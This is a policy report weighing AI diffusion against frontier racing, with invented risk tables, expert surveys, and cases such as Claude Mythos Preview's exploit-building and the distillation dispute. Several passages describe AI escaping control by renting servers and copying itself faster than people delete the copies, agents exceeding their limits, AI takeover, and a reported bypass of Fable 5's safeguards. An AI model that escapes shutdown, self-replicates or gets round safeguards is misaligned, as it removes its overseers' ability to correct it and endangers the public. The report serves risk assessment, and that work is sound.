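Trailing models are weaker but far more numerous. The expected number of uncontained failures a year is the number of deployments, times the yearly chance that each one fails seriously, times the chance that nobody contains the failure. All the figures below are invented.

| | Deployments | Chance of serious failure | Chance that nobody contains it | Uncontained failures a year |
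|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier systems inside developers | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Trailing models, strong containment | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Trailing models, weaker containment | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

In both rows for trailing models, 100 deployments a year fail seriously. Trailing models match the frontier's risk of loss of control if one in a thousand of these failures gets past every attempt to contain it. If trailing models can't survive a determined attempt to shut them down, the chance in the fourth column is zero, and so is their risk of loss of control, however many are deployed.

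Whether it stays at zero depends on what an escape requires. If a system has to outwit the best defenders of its time, trailing models may never manage it, because the defenders keep getting better tools. But a fixed level of ability may be enough, such as the ability to rent servers, earn enough to pay for them and make copies of itself faster than people delete the copies. Open-weight models would then reach that level some time after frontier models do, and nobody could withdraw them.

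Timing also matters. Copies of one model share its faults, so a hundred failures might come in a single week and overwhelm responders who could have handled two a week all year. The harm also has to be comparable. An uncontained frontier system would probably do more damage than an uncontained trailing system, unless operators had given the trailing system access to power grids, payments or weapons.

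Passive loss of control can happen with a much less capable model. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. A mediocre model could cause that disruption if a country's hospitals or courts depended on it.

For active loss of control, the evidence suggests that b is currently smaller than the risk from frontier racing, mainly because the catalogued agents could not have withstood a serious attempt to shut them down. This evidence is already ageing, because the catalogue began with an assessment in February and March 2026 and both frontier and open-weight models have improved since. The size of b also depends heavily on the form of diffusion. A chatbot that can only answer questions adds very little to it, while an open-weight agent with standing access to shared infrastructure could add a lot.

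## Checking whether racing also causes misuse

The remaining unknown in the table of added harms is c, the misuse that racing adds. Racing can bring dangerous abilities within more people's reach sooner, and it can leave the strongest AI with a government or company that abuses it. So c may not be close to zero, even though diffusion is the option that by definition puts AI into more hands. If c is as large as a, the misuse that diffusion adds, a country can't lower its misuse risk by racing instead.

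### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

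Anthropic traces these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Developers compete hard on both, so a race can produce a capable hacking tool that nobody set out to build. Anthropic also reported a similar result in biology. Models of the same class, which it had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Making such predictions is much easier than designing a dangerous virus.

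Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The group later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic expected attackers to get similar tools soon and wanted defenders to fix flaws before then.

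| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected defenders | – |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards | 63 days |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends access for everyone | 66 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access | 85 days |
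| September | An American developer reports that an open-weight model is comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits | About 5 months |
| 6 October | Anthropic sorts access for security professionals into three tiers | 182 days |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version, Fable 5. But the version released after 63 days did not give the public the model's full hacking ability. When separate AI systems detect a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around Fable 5's safeguards and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute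 (AISI) made some progress in a brief test.

The suspension in June followed a narrower bypass. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the export controls barred foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. By that account, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help.

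Outside evidence confirms that Mythos Preview was a large advance, at least in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

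It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

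The ability to build exploits first reached this level at the frontier, but that does not make racing the cause. A developer that cared only about speed would not have held the model back for two months. The June release shows more signs of haste, since Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely and as soon as it could. To do so, it accepted overly broad safeguards that blocked customers' requests for harmless work, and it doubled the number of technical staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

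### What a faster frontier does to the time for defense

Suppose racing brings a dangerous ability to the frontier x months sooner and shortens the adaptation buffer by y months. The ability then becomes widely available x + y months sooner. If x and y are both six, that is a year sooner, which would mean a one-time increase in risk of 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, based on the earlier biology forecasts.

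Defenders lose more from a shorter buffer than from an earlier frontier date. If the buffer shrinks from twelve months to six, they have half the time to repair their systems, whereas if only the frontier date moves, they start earlier but have as long as before.

The buffer has been short for hacking. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI found that it performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model from February. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, reached a similar estimate, though its full assessment put GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models.

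Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially no longer useful for telling the best models apart. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models.

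In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites this finding, though its foreword does not name the developer. The developer has a commercial interest in such a finding, but a five-month lag behind Mythos Preview is consistent with the government tests of the earlier model.

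Z.ai did take some care before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, letting vetted security partners examine the model for two weeks (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Once the weights were public, nobody could recall them. The House committee estimates that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Anthropic could decide when to release its own model to the public, but not when the buffer ended.

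### Distillation and theft

Followers can catch up with the leader partly through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. This example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

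Racing makes distillation more useful, because each new public model gives followers a better model to copy. Restricting a model slows copying as well as direct misuse, since outsiders have to query a model to distill it. Anthropic also built Fable 5 to pass suspected distillation requests to its weaker model. The company warned that copying could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards.

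On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the agencies' account, in which Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. Companies hid such requests behind fraudulent accounts and resellers that strip out identifying data. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach.

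The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

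How much distillation has narrowed the gap matters more here than whether it is fair. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, blocking distillation could lengthen the buffer considerably. GLM-5.3 gives some support to the other view, because Z.ai also trained it through practice on hacking tasks, which doesn't require distilling an American model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not hold up over time.

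Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). A country that funds frontier AI development can't assume that the results will stay within its borders, or that its own products are built entirely on domestic work.

Racing can lead to misuse more directly through theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, alleging that he had stolen AI trade secrets and shared them with two Chinese companies. A thief who copied a model's weights would get all of its abilities and could remove its safeguards. Developers in a hurry are easier to steal from if they think security slows them down. But a government that stole a model would probably keep it for its own use, so theft may increase misuse by states more than misuse by criminals.

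### Open weights as a way to compete

A developer that can't build the most capable models can compete by giving its models away. The House committee describes this as a deliberate Chinese strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help leading developers bear heavy losses. The committee expects users to become dependent on the models and prices to rise later. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

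American companies use these models extensively. Airbnb's customised Qwen models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. The House chairmen compare the trend with the use of Huawei's network equipment. They warn that removal could take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

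The chairmen, both Republicans, want American developers to offer their own downloadable models. These could reduce dependence on China, but they would also add to the capable systems that nobody can withdraw. A policy meant to win a race between countries would then increase the kind of diffusion that matters most for misuse.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presents it as part of a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI. The release came eleven days after the House report, too soon to be a response to it. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4% on the company's own coding tasks, behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85.3% but ahead of GPT-5.5 at 55.3%. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models whose hacking ability had alarmed AISI in April. Coding scores don't measure hacking, so Ergo may be a poor tool for attackers,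 but its release shows how quickly competition can make recent frontier-level coding skill free to download.

Attackers already use open tools. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee, citing public reports, describes the attacker's tool as open-source Chinese software running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded without it, since hackers have also robbed banks without AI.

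An assessor has to decide where to count such releases. Amazon and Z.ai were competing for customers as well as trying to build the most capable system, and some competition for customers would also happen under an adoption-first strategy. A release belongs under c only if racing caused it or brought it forward, and the assessor should then leave it out of a. Counting the same downloaded model under both would make both strategies look more dangerous.

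### How adoption pays for frontier work

Frontier models are expensive, and developers recover part of the cost from customers. The Generative AI Newsletter reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's sales had tripled in three months to an annual rate of $30 billion. The figure is rough and the source is weak, but even a third of that amount would pay for a lot of research.

The effect can compound. Suppose a developer spends 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales on frontier work, and each dollar of frontier work later brings in two dollars of sales. A billion dollars of extra sales pays for $300 million of frontier work. That brings in another $600 million in sales, which pays for $180 million more frontier work, and so on. Total extra spending on frontier work approaches $300 million / (1 − 0.6), or $750 million, which is two and a half times the first round. These numbers are invented, and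 shortages of chips or customers would slow the cycle.

An adoption-first government may therefore help to pay for a race it doesn't want to join. If its schools and ministries rent American models, some of the money goes towards the next American model. A frontier-first government has the opposite problem, because its developers need customers and so have a reason to spread their models. Anthropic described the launch of Fable 5, which cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many people as possible.

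Open-weight adoption does not close this loop in the same way. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese model developer. Their use of Chinese models spreads AI without directly funding Chinese frontier work, and it may take sales from American developers. A government that puts adoption first therefore faces a tradeoff, because renting monitored services contributes less to misuse but more to racing than downloading models does. Lost sales might slow frontier development in America, or they might push companies to race harder for a lead that customers would pay for.

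### Misuse by the winner

The estimate of misuse risk so far covers criminals, terrorists and hostile states attacking from outside, but the developer or government that wins a race could also misuse what it has built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed their critical infrastructure. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by locating every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, and could then impose its will on everyone.

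They also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow from within. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI systems did those jobs and reliably obeyed, a small group could seize power without those people's help. A company with a large enough lead in AI could attempt something similar, or sell a government the systems to do it.

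This danger is misuse rather than loss of control, because the AI does what its operator wants. But it comes from racing, so it fits neither half of the common claim. The many-actors formula doesn't help assess this danger when N is one and that actor controls the strongest system in the world. Diffusion may even reduce the danger, because a country whose rivals have comparable systems will find it harder to dominate them.

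The way experts categorize risks can hide misuse that racing causes. Barnett and Scher rated misuse as low for an American national project, but they rated the risk of a permanent authoritarian order separately, as high. If people used AI to impose that order, that would be misuse under this report's definition, and the ratings would give much less support to the idea that racing adds little misuse.

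Any estimate of this risk is a guess. Suppose racing raises the chance of a strategic monopoly from 1% to 5%, and a winner has a one in ten chance of using it for conquest or tyranny. Racing then adds a one-time risk of 0.4 percentage points, similar to the low end of the biology forecasts for one year, though the harm could last for generations. The monopoly may never happen. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the Soviet Union. The five-month lag in hacking also suggests that rivals would catch up before a winner could do much with its lead, unless AI began to improve itself very quickly. Fast copying thus raises the risk of misuse by many people while lowering the risk of misuse by one winner.

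Less extreme coercion doesn't require a monopoly. A government could put pressure on a country whose hospitals or banks depend on its AI by restricting access. The June export controls cut off Fable 5's users around the world for 19 days, although they were meant to contain a security risk. The House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

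### Racing out of fear of misuse

Some people worried about misuse might conclude that they should race. An argument from 2023 sets out the reasoning for a developer that fears misuse more than accidents and believes it is more responsible than its competitors. It gives three reasons:

1. Whoever controls AGI will have enormous power over everyone else, so a responsible developer should get there before a worse one.
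2. Weaker AI may let many people build bioweapons or launch huge cyberattacks before anyone has a defense, so a responsible developer should hurry to build a defensive system.
3. Jailbreaks are hard to prevent, so it is safer to reach AGI early and with few public releases, selling only enough along the way to pay for the work.

Under this argument, haste still leaves less time to understand AI systems and makes accidents more likely, so the argument isn't an endorsement of racing. In the table's terms, it implies that c is below zero for a responsible developer, while d, the loss-of-control risk that racing adds, is above zero. That would be a real tradeoff between the two risks, so the argument is among the best support for the common claim.

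Governments and companies already use the first reason. When it announced Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead. But every racer can consider itself the responsible one, and if they all act on this, the race speeds up regardless of who is right. Keeping AI from worse actors also requires a lasting lead. Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted about five months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already ahead of the trend when Epoch AI compared their models. A responsible developer also may not keep control of what it builds. The US government decided in June who could use Anthropic's models, and a future government could want them for other purposes.

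Glasswing is the best evidence for the second reason. Defenders got Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got Fable 5, and months before anyone could download a comparable model. They used that time to find and repair serious flaws. But disclosed flaws are not always repaired, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the gain came from the new model rather than the funding. If existing models could have found most of the flaws with enough funding, governments could have bought much of the defense without racing. The 2023 argument also relies on global deterrence and surveillance, which are much more powerful than a tool for finding flaws. They would protect people from terrorists by giving somebody the kind of power described as the danger in the first reason.

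The third reason has held up worst. Anthropic kept its most dangerous version restricted, as the argument recommends, but it released a safeguarded version to the public within about two months. A developer that needs revenue from customers to fund the race has trouble limiting its releases. The safeguards on Fable 5 have also worked better than the argument would suggest, since the reported bypass unlocked little that weaker models could not do. More capability spread through other developers' open-weight releases, which Anthropic could not prevent by restricting its own models. Limiting deployment also doesn't guarantee containment, as the incident involving OpenAI's unreleased prototype at Hugging Face showed.

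## Weighing misuse against loss of control

Diffusion and racing each add to both risks, but a government may find that one strategy limits misuse better and the other limits loss of control better. To choose between the strategies, it has to compare the two risks on a common scale.

### Six steps for comparing the risks

An assessor can work through six steps, taking each one for both risks under both strategies:

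1. Define an outcome and a period, and estimate the probability of that outcome.
2. Estimate its severity as a range of possible deaths.
3. Judge whether survivors could recover and whether the government could still change course.
4. Judge when the danger would arrive, and whether it comes once or returns every year.
5. Find out whether smaller failures would give warning, and who would act on them.
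6. Estimate how far affordable policies would reduce the risk.

Multiplying probability by severity gives expected deaths. The other steps are harder to quantify, but they can change the decision. A government might accept more expected deaths from a danger it could notice and correct than from one it would discover too late.

### What experts expected in 2025 and 2026

The most direct comparison of the two risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 international experts conducted over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more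 than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The average answer was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to misuse, and about 17% for misalignment. These figures are too close to rank the two risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages come from partly different groups. The 95% confidence interval for the weapons and cyberattacks average runs from 15% to 28%, and individual answers varied more widely than that. Another category, dangerous capabilities, scored 21.5%, but it combines harm from malicious users with harm from misaligned systems.

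National security practitioners worry most about misuse. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, most of them current or former US officials, between April and July 2026, and 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. But they also gave a high estimate for loss of control. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which announced the results, describes the outcome more strictly, as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The survey closed six days before OpenAI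 disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasts made in May and June 2026 of deaths on a much larger scale. The median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, though agents that can break into a company on their own are arguably already beyond that. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. None of these forecasts separates misuse from loss of control.

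| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks | 2025–2030 | 21% (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts | Catastrophe from misalignment | 2025–2030 | About 17% (mean) |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | National security practitioners | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% (median) |
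| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | To 2050 | 1% or 5% (medians) |

### Why the figures don't share a scale

The 33% for loss of control and the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks don't show that loss of control is the likelier danger, because the 33% covers twice as long a period and sets no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that escaped to a rented server, evaded every attempt to delete it and hurt nobody could count as a loss of control without being a catastrophe.

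Many of the practitioners seem to have drawn this distinction. About 87% gave AI at least a 10% chance of operating outside human control within ten years, but only one in four gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at least a 10% chance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% of them put the chance of loss of control at 10% or more and the chance of a global catastrophe below 10%. An assessor therefore can't assume that losing control of AI would kill everyone.

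Risk estimates depend heavily on the minimum death toll being considered. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert's estimate fell from 62% to 5% or less when the threshold rose from 50 deaths to roughly 800 million. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Definitions also vary in some of the public argument about "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

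Comparing forecasts also requires converting them to the same time period. The 1.5% yearly risk of a large epidemic in the earlier biology forecasts, for example, comes to 7.3% over five years if it stays constant. Even then, the 7.3% can't be compared directly with the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, because the 21% includes attacks that do only financial damage.

Means and medians can also differ greatly. If nine experts answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Part of any gap between two surveys may arise because one reports the mean and the other the median.

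### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an adoption-first strategy carries a 10% chance of a misuse catastrophe and a 1% chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe, while a frontier-first strategy carries a 4% chance of misuse and a 3% chance of loss of control. These invented figures fit the common claim that diffusion carries a higher risk of misuse and racing a higher risk of loss of control.

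If misuse would kill 10 million people and loss of control would kill all 8 billion, expected deaths are:

- Adoption-first: 10% × 10 million + 1% × 8 billion = 81 million
- Frontier-first: 4% × 10 million + 3% × 8 billion = about 240 million

If each catastrophe would kill 10 million instead, the totals are 1.1 million and 0.7 million, and frontier-first becomes the better choice. Only the assumed severity of loss of control has changed, not the probabilities.

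| Deaths if control is lost | Expected deaths, adoption-first | Expected deaths, frontier-first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.1 million | 0.7 million |
| 30 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 8 billion | 81 million | 240 million |

Frontier-first lowers the chance of misuse by six percentage points and raises the chance of loss of control by two, so the two strategies lead to the same expected deaths if loss of control is three times as deadly as misuse. If it is deadlier than that, adoption-first is better, even if loss of control doesn't cause extinction.

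If loss of control means extinction, a very small increase in its probability outweighs the whole gain from reducing misuse. Cutting the chance of misuse from 10% to 4% saves 600,000 expected lives, while each percentage point of extinction risk adds 80 million expected deaths. An increase of 0.0075 percentage points, or about one chance in 13,000, therefore cancels the gain. The increase in the example is about 267 times as large.

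It therefore matters a great deal whether frontier-first raises or lowers the chance of loss of control. Advocates of a large lead think it would leave time for precautions. If they were right, and frontier-first lowered the chance to 0.9% instead of raising it to 3%, its expected deaths would be about 72 million, compared with 81 million for adoption-first, and it would be better on both misuse and loss of control.

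A government might also care about more than expected deaths. If the two catastrophes are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 89% under adoption-first and 93% under frontier-first. A government that mainly wanted to avoid both would choose frontier-first, even though that strategy has three times the expected deaths.

### Recovery, timing, warning and policy

A comparison of expected deaths doesn't account for whether anyone would be left to rebuild. Governments could still tighten access to AI, improve their defenses and change strategy after an attack that killed 10 million people, but not after a complete AI takeover. But some misuse would also be hard to undo, such as a dictatorship using AI to make itself permanent, and some loss of control can be contained. Hugging Face, for example, stopped its intruders within days. Assessors should therefore judge case by case whether the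 harm could be reversed.

The dangers may also arrive at different times. Criminals already use AI, whereas the most severe loss of control would probably require systems that don't exist yet. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected AI with roughly human-level general ability by 2032, and superintelligence about five years later. Misuse risk also recurs, and a constant 1% a year adds up to 9.6% over ten years. Comparing one year of misuse risk with the total risk of an AI takeover would therefore understate misuse. A government has more time to prepare for a later danger, but this helps only if it starts before the danger arrives.

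Warnings could lower both risks. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute survey thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. On loss of control, however, the practitioners saw no institution with a mechanism for acting on a warning sign. When asked whether operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, stop it and restore safe behavior, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Misuse is probably easier to respond to, because an attempted attack has a culprit whom police can pursue under existing laws.

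The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also estimated how much pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would reduce each risk. They expected the chance of catastrophe to fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. Both reductions are a little under half, which gives no strong reason to prioritize one risk over the other. The experts expected a larger relative fall, from about 17% to 7%, for competitive dynamics, in which a race leads developers to release unsafe systems.

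These reductions are rough estimates. The survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and a high risk can fall further than a low one. Still, the estimates suggest that a government's choice of safety measures could matter as much as its choice of strategy.

### The case for giving extinction special weight

Some people consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all later generations. If an assessor counts 100 billion future people as well as the 8 billion alive now, the extra loss-of-control risk that cancels the gain on misuse falls from 0.0075 to about 0.0006 percentage points. Extinction also leaves no chance to learn and do better next time.

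Other arguments for taking the risk seriously don't depend on counting future people. Rendall and colleagues think the possible harm is so great that ignoring the warnings would be foolish, even for somebody who thinks they are probably unfounded. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

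The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI well enough to base policy on it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses records of similar events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a physical model, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and how governments will respond. The third way is personal judgment, and people's estimates differ enormously.

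Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed widely about the risk of extinction by AI before 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Such events almost never happen, so telling the two forecasters apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or make forecasts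 about it, which would raise the estimates.

Their political objection is that governments owe people a justification they can examine. In their view, a state shouldn't restrict freedom, for example by banning the release of open models, because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the uncertainty.

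This is a strong argument against treating the 3% in the example as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the real figure is small. The same argument applies to the 10% for misuse, because no AI-assisted attack has killed 10 million people. An assessor who rejects only one of these estimates as speculative has favored one strategy before the comparison starts.

The loss-of-control estimates in this example could be far too high without changing the decision. If both probabilities are 100 times too high, expected deaths are 1.8 million for adoption-first and 2.8 million for frontier-first, so the ranking stays the same. It reverses only if both probabilities are more than about 267 times too high. A government that chose frontier-first because it considered all such figures useless would still be acting as if the extra extinction risk were below one in 13,000, and it would have no better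 evidence for that than for the figures it rejected.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows whether a given policy raises or lowers the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands could make catastrophe more likely, partly because one failure could then affect everybody. If they are right, lowering the estimates doesn't help, because the policy would still raise the risk.

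If an assessor gives extinction infinite weight, any increase in its probability, however small, outweighs every other consideration. But slower AI progress also has a tiny chance of leading to extinction, by leaving humanity unable to stop some other disaster. The assessor would then have infinite losses on both sides and no way to compare them. It is more useful to calculate the result with and without a finite extra weight on extinction, and to report whether the decision changes.

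### Whether misuse could kill everyone

The example makes loss of control look worse partly because of the assumption that only loss of control can cause extinction. Misuse might also cause it, if somebody released several engineered diseases at once or ordered a very capable AI system to kill everyone.

A human attacker would find it much harder to kill everyone than to kill millions. An attacker's disease would have to reach isolated places, and it couldn't plan around people's attempts to avoid it. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out that governments took radical steps against COVID-19, including stay-at-home orders, and could do so again for a natural or engineered disease. A hostile superintelligence could keep adapting to whatever the survivors did. This is a reason to think that loss of control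 is more likely than misuse to cause extinction, though misuse could also cause it.

In the example, about one misuse catastrophe in three would have to kill everyone for the strategies to tie. That share seems far too high for a typical biological attack. But the example assumes that every loss-of-control catastrophe kills everyone. If only one in 100 did and the rest killed 10 million people each, the strategies would tie if one misuse catastrophe in 400 killed everyone. An assessor therefore needs a range of severities for both risks, including a small chance of extinction from misuse.

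### When racing pays for the racer

A risk can be worth taking for one competitor and still be unacceptable to everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in 2023 against people who wanted to call the AI race suicidal. He thought winning could bring a huge benefit even with a 10% chance of AI takeover. A developer might also believe that if it held back, a rival would take much of the same risk. Christiano suggested such a developer could expect racing faster to add only 0.03 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of the future it gained.

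Suppose a developer expects to get 20% of the future's wealth and influence if there is no AI takeover, and the chance of a takeover is 10%. Racing faster raises that share to 30% and the chance of a takeover to 10.3%, so the developer's overall expected share rises from 18% to about 27%. The extra share comes from other people, who also face the added risk. If a takeover would kill everyone, the extra 0.3 percentage points add 24 million expected deaths.

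Christiano therefore thought that the public didn't need to prove that the race was suicidal to object to it. He called a 10% risk obviously too high and wanted to keep the chance of takeover below 1%. Even a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths if a takeover kills everyone. He thought a society making reasonable trade-offs might accept a 1% risk, but that a government shouldn't let developers take it without wider public input.

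The same reasoning applies to countries. A government could gain from racing while people abroad bear most of the added risk without any say in the decision.

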